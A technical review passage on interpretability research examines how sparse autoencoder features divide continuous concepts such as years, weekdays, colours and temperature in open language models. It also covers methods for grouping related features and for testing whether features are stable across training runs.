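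*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026), a replication with open models, offers a partial check on the smoothness criterion. It used public sparse autoencoders and ranked features only by their variance between counts. Among the top five features, one in Llama 3.1 8B peaked near character 62 and one in Gemma 2 9B peaked near character 69. In GPT-2, the curves were less clean and more concentrated at the ends of the range. GPT-2 models also predicted at most 20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 78% for Gemma 2 9B. This suggests that the ranking doesn't create the order by itself, since it gave a less orderly result in a model that does the task badly.

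In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the full range from 0 to 149. This is weak evidence of an orderly division, because 20 peaks at random positions would span about 135 characters on average. The researchers also projected the average activations onto the space spanned by the selected features' directions. The projections nearly reproduced the count curve in Llama and Gemma. This test is easier to pass than the reconstruction by Gurnee and colleagues, because it ignores how active the features are.

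T-Tech wrapped all of its text at 150 characters, so the number of characters since the last line break and the number remaining always add up to 150. A feature for 60 characters since the break would have the same curve as a feature for 90 characters remaining.

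## Years, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B

Each character-count feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku covers one continuous range of counts. After studying synthetic shapes, Bhalla and colleagues turned to Llama 3.1 8B and found some year features that are active once every ten years and others that cover a decade. They concluded that dictionaries for this model dilute concepts, so that many overlapping features share each one. The tuning curves alone don't establish this dilution, and the way the model splits a year into tokens may explain part of the pattern.

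### Twenty-five dictionaries and nine concepts

Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 sparse autoencoders on layer-19 activation vectors, which have 4,096 entries, from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. The autoencoders had 32,768 or 65,536 features each and covered the five types from L1 to Matryoshka. All except the L1 autoencoders had a budget of 64, 128 or 256 active features per token.

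The main experiments used only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance in new activations. By the reported figures, 16 of the 25 passed, including all six with a budget of 256 but only three of the six with a budget of 64. High budgets led to dilution on the synthetic shapes, so this filter may make dilution look more common than it is across all 25.

They then ran prompts for nine concepts through the model and took the layer-19 vector at the last token of each.

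| Concept | Reported shape | Inputs | Template or source | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Helix | 199 | "The date is [year]" | Last part of the year |
| Days of the week | Circle | 420 | "It's [time] on [day]" | The day |
| Colours | Paraboloid | About 900 | "The hex code [code] is for the color" | "color" |
| Temperature | Line | 150 | "Today it's [number] degrees Fahrenheit outside" | "outside" |
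| Age | Line | 99 | "They are [number] years old." | Full stop |
| Geography | Tree | About 4,000 | "The geographical coordinates [numbers] are in the country of" | "of" |
| Formality | Line | 1,000 | Existing labelled dataset | Varies |
| Sentence length | Line | 5,000 | WikiText | Varies |
| Political bias | Line | Varies | Existing texts, varied with GPT-5 | Varies |

For colours, temperature, age and geography, all prompts about the same concept end in the same token. Prompts about days and years end in the value itself, so a feature may respond to how the value is written.

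### Features for digits and decades

For each autoencoder, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activity of the top ten features across the years. Most autoencoders had individual features for the ones digit. Such a feature might be active in 1907, 1917, 1927 and so on, but not in the years between. Other features carried information about the decade, and several features often responded to the same stretch of years.

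The periodic curves are unlikely to be due to chance, even though there is only one prompt per year. If the 199 years are consecutive, a feature for years ending in 7 has about 20 separate peaks, all at the expected years. However, a single template can't show whether the same features would respond to 1987 in other sentences, such as one about the class of 1987.

Neither the plot's caption nor the surrounding text states the rule for choosing the ten features or the scale of their activity. Suppose all features have a peak activity of 1 and the researchers rank them by the variance of their activity across years. A feature active in one year out of ten has a variance of 0.09, while one active in a single decade out of twenty has a variance of about 0.05. Ten features, one for each digit, would then fill the plot, and no decade features would appear. The mix of curves in a top ten is therefore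 a poor guide to how common each kind is in the dictionary.

The usual summary measures also describe periodic curves poorly. The effective number of values doesn't depend on the order of the years, so a ones-digit feature active on 20 years scores the same as a feature that covers two whole decades. The digit feature's tuning width is one year if measured at a single peak, and almost the entire range if measured from the first peak to the last.

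A grid with a row for each decade and a column for each final digit separates these cases. The columns explain all of the variance in a pure digit feature's activity, and the rows explain all of it for a pure decade feature. If a feature is active only for 1969 in a grid of 200 years, the columns explain 4.5% of the variance and the rows 9.5%. Bhalla and colleagues plot the curves but report no such index, so readers can't count how many features of each type the dictionaries contain.

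### Where the tokenizer cuts a year

According to *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B's tokenizer splits numbers from left to right into groups of three digits, so the fourth digit always falls in the second token. The year 1987, for example, becomes "198" and "7". The splitting rule in PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer*, which has Llama 3 as its default, also allows at most three digits per token.

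The vector for 1987 in these experiments is the one at the token "7", which is also the last token of all other years ending in 7. A feature that only detects the token "7" would therefore be active once every ten years, even if it had nothing to do with dates.

The decade features also match the token split, because "198" identifies the decade. They show that the model has moved information forward from the previous token, since "7" alone doesn't contain the decade. But a feature that responds to "198" one token back would have a perfect decade curve even if it carried no information that 1989 is closer to 1990 than to 1940.

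The reported shapes fit this explanation. Years, temperatures and ages are all numbers, but only the year prompts end in a bare digit, and only the years form a helix. A helix combines a steady trend with a repeating turn. If each turn takes ten years, the last token could produce the repetition.

However, the model's representation of number might itself repeat every ten units. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) modelled numbers up to 99 as a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and found that language models such as GPT-J use this helix for addition. On three of five other tasks, principal component analysis, which assumes no periods, captured more of what affected the answer, so the helix is probably not the whole representation.

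*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) provides evidence from a closer relative, Llama 3 8B. It trained probes that place the ten digits around a circle and read each digit of a number from the model's activations. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. The tokenizer doesn't separate the digits of these numbers, so a model that represents them individually must have learned to do so.

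New prompts could distinguish between these explanations. For example, the table shows how a feature that is active on years ending in 7 should respond if it detects the token "7", any number with a ones digit of 7, or only years with that digit.

| Prompt ends in | Last token | Token "7" | Any ones digit of 7 | Only years ending in 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year 1987 | "7" | Active | Active | Active |
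| Room number 1987 | "7" | Active | Active | Silent |
| The year 987 | "987" | Silent | Active | Active |
| An age of 37 | "37" | Silent | Active | Silent |

Another option is to measure activity at a fixed word after the year, such as "was" in "The year 1987 was". If activity there still has a ten-year period, the model has carried the ones digit forward. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may leave the digit at its own token and retrieve it only when needed.

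The existing curves may contain clues too. If the digits lie on a circle, a feature for 7 might respond weakly to 6 and 8, and a feature for 9 might respond weakly to 8 and 0. There is no reason to expect this of a feature for one token. Ranges that cross a decade boundary would also be informative, because a feature that is active from 1939 to 1945, for example, can't depend only on "193" or only on "194".

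Most of the autoencoders have digit features, but this doesn't settle the question. They were all trained on the same model's activations, so the tokenizer affects them all in the same way.

### Hue and sentence length

The colour prompts avoid this problem because they all end in "color". The model must infer the colour from a hex code, a string of letters and digits that specifies amounts of red, green and blue. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the features' activity against hue (position on the colour wheel) and described the result as mixed selectivity.

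Some of this could come from the choice of axis. Hue is circular, so a feature for red can have a peak at each end of the plot. Colours also vary in lightness and saturation, and the activations form a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface on which a single number can't specify a position. A feature for dark colours would respond at several unrelated hues if those hues had more dark examples among the 900.

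Plotting against both hue and lightness would distinguish such a feature from one that really responds to, say, blue and orange. With 30 ranges of hue and five of lightness, the 900 colours would average six per combination, which is enough to spot large differences but not to measure a smooth curve.

The features also showed mixed selectivity for sentence length, but the inputs there are natural text, so it is harder to rule out that the features respond to something else in the sentence. For example, long sentences are more likely to contain lists, quotations and subordinate clauses. A feature with two humps could respond to two ranges of length, or to two kinds of content that are common at those lengths.

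### Maps of the days

For days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues mapped which feature is most active at each point in the space around the circle:

1. Find the three principal components of the activations on the day prompts.
2. Sample points throughout the three-dimensional space that these components define.
3. Run each point through the autoencoder and colour it by the most active feature.
4. Use the autoencoder's reconstruction error to set the size of the point, as a rough estimate of how plausible it is as a real activation.

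In these maps, features were selective for individual days, but the shape of their regions depended on the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders separated the days by angle, like slices of a pie, while L1 autoencoders used flat boundaries that need not meet at a common centre.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, treat sparse autoencoders as solutions to an optimisation problem and ask whether they are biased towards certain kinds of concept. The encoder suggests how the shapes of the regions can differ. Let *w*ᵢ be the encoder weights of feature *i* and *b*ᵢ its bias. When features *i* and *j* are the two most active, the border between their regions is where their activities are equal:

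$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot x + (b_i - b_j) = 0$$

If the two biases are equal, only the direction of *x* determines which feature is more active, so the regions are wedges. If the biases differ, the border between the regions doesn't pass through the origin.

Suppose two features have encoder directions of length one at 0 and 90 degrees. If their biases are equal, the border between their regions lies at 45 degrees at any distance from the origin. If the bias of the feature at 90 degrees is lower by 0.5, the border lies at about 66 degrees at distance 1 and 52 degrees at distance 3. An activation at 60 degrees would then move from the first feature's region to the second's if it grew stronger without changing direction. Part of what the maps show therefore comes from the autoencoder, not the language model.

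The maps also hide overlap, because each point shows only the most active feature. If five features are active on Tuesday, four of them don't appear, so a diluted circle can look as neatly divided as a shattered one.

The maps also colour the space between the days, where Gupta and colleagues found no activations from ordinary web text. A low reconstruction error there doesn't show that the model ever produces such an activation. An autoencoder might reconstruct a blend of Tuesday and Wednesday well simply because it has a feature for each.

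### Rebuilding a shape one feature at a time

To see what the features contribute together, Bhalla and colleagues also reconstructed the activations from a limited set of them. If *G* is the set they keep and *b* is the decoder's bias, the partial reconstruction is

$$\hat x_G = b + \sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

At any concept value where no feature in *G* is active, the reconstruction equals the bias. If *G* has few features, much of the concept manifold can therefore collapse to a single point. Each added feature shifts the part of the manifold where it is active along its decoder direction.

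In Goodfire's temperature example, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at the cold end of the range, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the hot end. If both are inactive at mild temperatures, a reconstruction from these two features alone has one line for cold temperatures and another for hot ones, with all the mild temperatures at the point where the lines meet. Other features are needed to separate the mild temperatures from each other.

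As Bhalla and colleagues added features, the reconstructions covered more of each shape, one roughly flat piece at a time. The reconstructions bend where a feature switches on or off, as the rebuilt character-count curve does.

By contrast, a few principal components described each whole shape smoothly. This comparison favours the components, because principal component analysis fits them to the concept's own prompts. The dictionary was trained to reconstruct general text, which probably included few sentences like the templates.

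### From overlapping curves to dilution

Bhalla and colleagues measured how many features a concept needs using restricted R-squared, which scores the reconstruction from a few selected features. The score rose as they allowed more features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions each shape occupies. If the dictionaries had captured the concepts, a small group of features would have been enough.

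Diagnosing dilution requires both the reconstruction scores and the tuning curves. The scores are evidence against capture, but they don't distinguish shattering from dilution, because both use many features. The curves show that many responses are local, that they overlap and that some of them repeat. The overlap helps distinguish dilution from shattering, but it doesn't rule out capture, because four broad features that capture a circle also have overlapping curves.

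The two results together still leave room for doubt, because a concept's true contribution to Llama's activations is unknown and the variation between its prompts has to be used as a proxy. This works reasonably well for temperature, where only the number changes. But most of the variation among 5,000 Wikipedia examples is unrelated to sentence length, and reconstructing it would take many features however the dictionary represents length.

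It is also unclear how many features should be needed to capture a concept. Since a feature's activity can't be negative, even a straight line centred on the bias needs two features, one for each half. Years may occupy more than the three dimensions of a helix, because the average activations for ten different last tokens can span nine dimensions. A dictionary with one feature per digit would then need ten features for the ones digit alone, and none of them would be redundant.

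The published score is harder to interpret because it is an average over concepts and autoencoders. If half of the concepts levelled off at three features and the other half at 40, the average would keep rising until 40, even though the dictionaries might have captured half of the concepts. The average also combines autoencoders with budgets of 64, 128 and 256 active features. Separate curves for each budget would test whether smaller budgets dilute concepts less.

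All of these results come from one layer of one model. Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of moving a day's activation depends on the layer, so the day features at layer 19 may not be typical of earlier layers.

### Labelling and steering single features

Bhalla and colleagues infer that a single feature gives only a narrow view of a concept, and that researchers should interpret and manipulate features in groups. Goodfire similarly argues that a feature's label can be accurate for one region but miss the overall structure. Someone who found only the cold-weather feature would have no reason to suspect that the model represents temperature as a continuous range.

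The labelled temperature features are an example of this problem, but they don't show how often it occurs. A test could give people one feature's label and ask them to predict its activity at every temperature, then repeat this with the labels of a whole group. A label for a single feature, such as "active below freezing", could still be accurate and informative.

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the shapes affect the model's output by moving activations along them. They divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and marked 5 to 10 evenly spaced points between each pair of neighbouring averages. They then took a prompt whose value was near the middle of the range, shifted its activation towards each point, and recorded the probabilities of certain next tokens. For temperature, they added ", which is" to the prompt and tracked words from "freezing"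 to "burning".

These shifts follow principal components, not the decoder directions of features. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether the model uses the shapes, but not about whether steering with a single feature works worse than steering with a group. To compare the two directly, one could increase the activity of one temperature feature, then of several neighbouring ones in sequence, and check which method produces the intended words with fewer side effects.

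The test for years is also indirect. Its target tokens are the numbers 17 to 21, presumably the first two digits of a year. But the tokenizer normally groups the first three digits of a four-digit year into one token, such as "198", so the model wouldn't usually begin its answer with "19". Even if it did, the century wouldn't show whether the model uses the decade or the ones digit.

For days, the size of the shift is a problem. In the procedure that the paper describes, the new activation is

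$$a' = a + (c - \mu)$$

where *a* is the original activation, *c* is the target point and μ is the average over the whole concept. On a line, a prompt near the middle is close to μ, so *a*′ ends up close to *c*. On a circle, μ is at the centre and no day is close to it. If the original prompt is about Wednesday and the target is Saturday, three days later, *a*′ ends up only one and a half days round from Wednesday, at less than half the circle's radius. Subtracting the average for Wednesday instead of μ would avoid this, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they replaced one character count with another.

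## Grouping features that share a concept and comparing dictionaries

Every tuning curve so far required a concept chosen in advance and inputs with known values. A dictionary with tens of thousands of features probably also has families of features for concepts that nobody has tested. Researchers can look for these families without labels by measuring which features have similar directions or are active on the same inputs. After finding a family, they can check whether another dictionary divides the concept in the same way.

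### Five measures of similarity

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of how closely two features are related:

- decoder cosine, the cosine similarity between the features' decoder directions
- conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is active when the other is
- correlation between the features' activities
- pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often the features are active together than two independent features would be
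- Ising coupling, the direct link between two features after a statistical model has accounted for all the others

Decoder cosine is the only one of these measures that needs no inputs, and Engels and colleagues used it to group features when they found the circle of days. But features for neighbouring values can have quite different directions. On a circle, neighbours are nearly parallel only if many features divide it finely. If seven features point at seven evenly spaced days, neighbouring directions are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.62, while directions three days apart have a cosine of −0.90. With four broad, evenly spaced features, neighbours are perpendicular and have a cosine of 0.

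*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Features for related prefixes, such as "ap" and "ad", look unrelated when judged by direction. Their median cosine similarity was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in one of 131,072.

The other four measures depend on the features' activity. The table shows their values for two features that are each active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, always at the same strength. The values in the Ising column are for a dictionary containing only these two features.

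| Tokens with both active | Conditional co-activation | Correlation | Pointwise mutual information | Ising coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | +∞ |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 3.9 | 1.32 |
| 10 (chance) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −∞ | −∞ |

Two features that divide a concept cleanly belong in the bottom row. Conditional co-activation and correlation barely distinguish them from unrelated features, while the last two measures do so clearly with enough data. Conditional co-activation is also misleadingly high for a feature that is active on nearly every token, because that feature is almost always active when any other feature is.

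### Fitting an Ising model

The Ising model comes from physics, and neuroscientists have used it to describe which neurons fire together. To apply it to a dictionary, Bhalla and colleagues first reduce each code to on/off states. The state *s*ᵢ is +1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not, so the model ignores how strongly a feature responds. The probability of a whole pattern of states is

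$$p(s) \propto \prod_i e^{h_i s_i} \prod_{i<j} e^{J_{ij} s_i s_j}$$

The field *h*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to be in the same state once the model has accounted for all the other features, and negative if they tend to be in opposite states. The odds that feature *i* is active follow from

$$\ln \frac{P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{others})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{others})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j$$

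Switching feature *j* on multiplies the odds that feature *i* is on by exp(4*J*ᵢⱼ), where *J*ᵢⱼ is the coupling between the two features. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

Unlike a correlation, a coupling leaves out indirect links. Suppose feature B has a coupling of 0.5 with both A and C, the coupling between A and C is 0, and all fields are zero. A and C still have a correlation of 0.21 because both tend to follow B. Couplings can only leave out this indirect link if the dictionary contains a feature like B. Features for thunder and lightning may still have a strong coupling because texts mention the two together, even though they aren't values of one concept.

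An exact fit would require summing over every possible pattern of feature states, and a dictionary of 512 features has 2⁵¹² patterns. Researchers instead use pseudolikelihood, which predicts each feature's state from the states of all the others. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) fits one logistic regression per unit and averages the two estimates of each pair's coupling. Bhalla and colleagues keep the two estimates equal during the fit, and choose the strength of the penalty on couplings with a criterion that balances accuracy against the number of links.

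They then apply Louvain community detection, an algorithm that looks for groups of features with stronger links within groups than between them. They use the absolute values of the couplings because features that exclude each other may also divide one concept between them. As a final check, they look for groups whose codes vary mainly along a few principal components.

Mutual exclusion is hard to establish for rare features. With 64 of 32,768 features active per token, the average feature is active on about 0.2% of tokens. In a sample of a million tokens, two independent features with that rate have about a 2% chance of never being active together. The dictionary has 537 million pairs of features, so if every feature had this rate, about 12 million unrelated pairs would look mutually exclusive by chance.

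### Signed cohesion

The signs of the couplings inside a group indicate how its features represent the concept. For a group *G* of |*G*| features, Bhalla and colleagues define signed cohesion as

$$\rho(G) = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{|G|\,(|G|-1)/2}$$

Here *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of pairs with positive and negative couplings. The denominator is the number of all pairs, so the result is the average sign. A group of three features has three pairs:

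| Pattern | Features 1 and 2 | Features 1 and 3 | Features 2 and 3 | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | + | + | + | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 |
| Shattering | − | − | − | (−1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1 |
| Mixed | + | + | − | (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33 |

The mixed pattern could occur if a feature for mild temperatures overlaps with a cold feature and a heat feature that are never active together.

Bhalla and colleagues classify a group as capture if its cohesion is at least a threshold τ, as shattering if it is at most −τ, and as dilution if it lies in between. They do not specify a value for τ. The mixed group's cohesion falls in the range for dilution when τ = 0.5, but in the range for capture when τ = 0.3. Shattering and dilution also require many more features than the concept has dimensions. Three features are too few for either on a circle, so the table illustrates only the signs.

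Four broad features that point north, east, south and west have a cohesion of only 0.33, even though this code is about as close to capture as a sparse autoencoder can get. In ordinary text, where the concept is usually absent, the four neighbouring pairs are often active together and have positive couplings. The two opposite pairs are never active together and have negative couplings, so the cohesion is (4 − 2)/6. The formula also ignores the strength of the couplings, so a coupling of 0.01 counts as much as one of 2.

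### Tests on nine features and on a whole dictionary

On the synthetic shapes, the Ising model grouped features without labels, and reconstructions from those groups reproduced all eight types of shape. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared the five measures on colours, days and temperature. They used labelled inputs to choose the top three features for each concept, then checked whether each measure gave high similarity between features of the same concept and low similarity between features of different concepts. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most clearly, while decoder cosine and correlation failed to separate them.

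Correlation may have failed because it depends on how strongly features activate. For example, two temperature features with activations of (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) at three temperatures are both active at all three, but their correlation on those inputs is −1.

Nine features make only 36 pairs, nine of them within a concept. The three concepts are also easy to tell apart, whereas a search through a full dictionary has to separate features for days from those for months, dates and clock times. Conditional co-activation succeeded, which suggests that the chosen features were often active together. Three features that each responded to a different day would have scored zero, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method can find shattered concepts.

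Bhalla and colleagues also tried several ways of plotting what a group represents, including plotting the features' activities and their partial reconstructions. Projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the three decoder directions reproduced the shapes of days and colours best. This projection doesn't depend on when the features are active, so it shows that their directions cover much of the concept's space, but not that the code preserves the shape.

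They then ran the full procedure on a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 features and an average of 64 active per token. Temperature, colour and political bias appeared as separate groups. The procedure also found a group they had not looked for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. A researcher could test that interpretation by writing sentences that report the same measurement with errors of 1%, 5% and 20%, and plotting the group's tuning curves.

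The three recovered concepts are among the nine that Bhalla and colleagues had studied with labels. Days of the week, which they used in the smaller test, are not one of the three. These examples show that the procedure can work, but we can't tell how often it does without knowing how many groups there were and how many made sense.

Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", mainly because of mixed selectivity. A feature that responds to both red and hot weather, for example, links the colour group to the temperature group. Louvain detection puts each feature in exactly one group, so either one of the two groups loses a member or the two merge. The dilution that Bhalla and colleagues reported in Llama's dictionaries also makes recovery less reliable, because mixed couplings don't form well-defined groups. Goodfire doesn't consider grouping features after training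 the most efficient approach, and has turned to methods such as block-sparse featurizers.

Xu tested whether groups found this way matter to a model, using attention heads instead of features. In two ordinary language models, removing a group did more damage than removing random heads, on both artificial and natural text. In one case, removing five heads raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for five random sets from the same layer. In a third model, which routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks, the grouping signal was 3.05 standard deviations above chance, but removing the group improved the model's predictions. Xu used existing labels for the heads to choose which groups to test, so a search without any labels might do worse.

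### Agreement between different autoencoders

Finding a family in one dictionary doesn't show that it exists in another. Bhalla and colleagues compared their autoencoders using optimal transport, which matches two sets of items with the least total mismatch and can match one item partly to each of several others. The dictionaries aligned weakly by decoder direction and only slightly better by activity on random training data. They aligned strongly by activity on inputs from a single concept. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries share the shapes that features represent together, not the features themselves.

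Some of this agreement between dictionaries follows from good reconstruction, because any code that can reconstruct the activations must distinguish Monday from Thursday, whatever its features are. A dictionary with four broad features on a circle and one with 24 narrow features can both preserve the order of the points, even though their tuning widths and coverage are completely different. Prompts from a single template also differ in little except the concept value, which leaves fewer ways for the dictionaries to differ. Repeating the comparison on equally uniform prompts about something without a smooth shape, such as surnames, would show how much of the agreement comes from the template.

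### Changing only the random seed

The autoencoders in that comparison differed in type as well as in their random starting weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the starting weights in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if its decoder cosine with some feature there was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries.

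They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The shares depend on the type of autoencoder and on its budget of active features:

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
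| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

L1 features are the most reproducible, but they reconstruct the activations less well. More training makes TopK features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after ten billion tokens. The stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned, because they almost disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights.

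Unstable features fire less often than stable ones and respond more to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them damages the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers remove four unstable features for every stable one. But together, the unstable features of one dictionary span nearly the same space as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries represent the same region of activation space using different directions.

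A test of this explanation used synthetic data with 80 ordinary directions and 20 that all lie in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Something similar might happen to a concept on a circle. But the unstable features in GPT-2 effectively span about 450 to 500 dimensions, or 59 to 65% of the model's 768, so the result doesn't show that they belong to circles or other low-dimensional shapes.

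A cosine threshold of 0.7 can also hide differences in how dictionaries divide a concept. Suppose two dictionaries each divide a circle among eight evenly spaced features, but the preferred angles in one are rotated by 22.5 degrees relative to the other. Every feature then has a counterpart in the other dictionary with a cosine of 0.92, so all eight count as reappearing, even though every border between features has moved by half a feature's range.

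### Crowded features recur more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether one dictionary is enough to predict which of its features will reappear in others. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each number of active features. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other dictionaries. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, most features were never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

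The best single predictor of a feature's stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding ranks the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. Combining crowding with five other statistics raises this to 87%. Lim and colleagues had expected crowded features to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions.

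They tested whether crowded features have matches only because many directions are nearby. They randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowding but breaks any real correspondence, and crowding then predicted matches no better than chance. The activity of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, and 0.95 for the most crowded tenth. In the example with eight features on a circle, each feature would share only half its range with its counterpart, giving a correlation of about 0.5. Most of the stable features therefore can't have shifted that far.

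This is encouraging for tuning curves, because features that divide a concept finely have close neighbours. But Lim and colleagues didn't examine features for particular concepts, and a crowded region may contain related topics rather than successive values. A family of seven features for the days of the week is also too small to include ten neighbours. All their runs used the training data in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries agree more than those from independent runs would.

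### Size, budget and encoder

Peng and colleagues dispute the view that features are mostly unstable. In their theory, a model has a fixed set of basic features, and larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features.

Some broad features lost coverage at medium dictionary sizes and regained it at larger ones. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to at least 88% of the inputs with each of four prefixes that start with "a". With 2,048 features, the broad feature covered all of the inputs with one prefix but only 24 to 39% of those with the other three, and each of those three prefixes had its own feature. With 131,072 features, the broad feature covered at least 93% of the inputs with every prefix, alongside the specific features.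 The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more active features, so it depended on the limit on active features as well as dictionary size. These results are for embedding models, and it is not yet known whether activations inside a language model behave the same way.

The encoder also contributes to disagreement. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced it with a search for the best sparse code for each input. This raised agreement between seeds by 17.6% for decoder directions and 35.9% for activities, compared with the average of six types of autoencoder. The second figure matters more for tuning curves, which researchers compute from activities.

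Dictionaries from different runs can also agree because they started from the same weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that this explained the gains of one method that had seemed to make dictionaries more stable. Agreement also depends on what is compared. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trained dictionaries to explain a language model's preference for one word over another, such as "bug" over "insect". A new dictionary recovered 72 to 75% of the related words that two earlier ones agreed on, but the full lists of related words varied between runs.

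### Testing whether a division recurs

One dictionary is enough to show that a model's activations contain information about a concept, because an encoder can respond differently to Tuesday and Wednesday only if the activations differ. The number of features, their preferred values and the borders between them are less certain, since they can change with the autoencoder's seed, type, size and budget.

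To find out which parts of a division are reproducible, a researcher could train several autoencoders with different seeds and data orders, choose features in each by the same rule, and match them by tuning curve instead of direction. If the border between two character-count features falls at 40, 41, 41, 42 and 40 characters in five dictionaries, the border is reproducible. If it falls at 22, 35, 41, 50 and 58, only the features' coverage of the whole range is reproducible.

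A border that recurs across training runs may still come from the training method, since every run has the same loss. Using synthetic data with a true set of directions, Choi and colleagues found that dictionaries that agreed with each other also tended to match those directions, with a correlation of 0.90. But points spread evenly around a circle have no true division into eight parts, so a method could choose the same eight directions every time without those directions being correct. Moving an activation across the border is a more direct test. If the model's output changes abruptly there, as Gupta and colleagues found between days in early layers, that is evidence that the model makes the same division.
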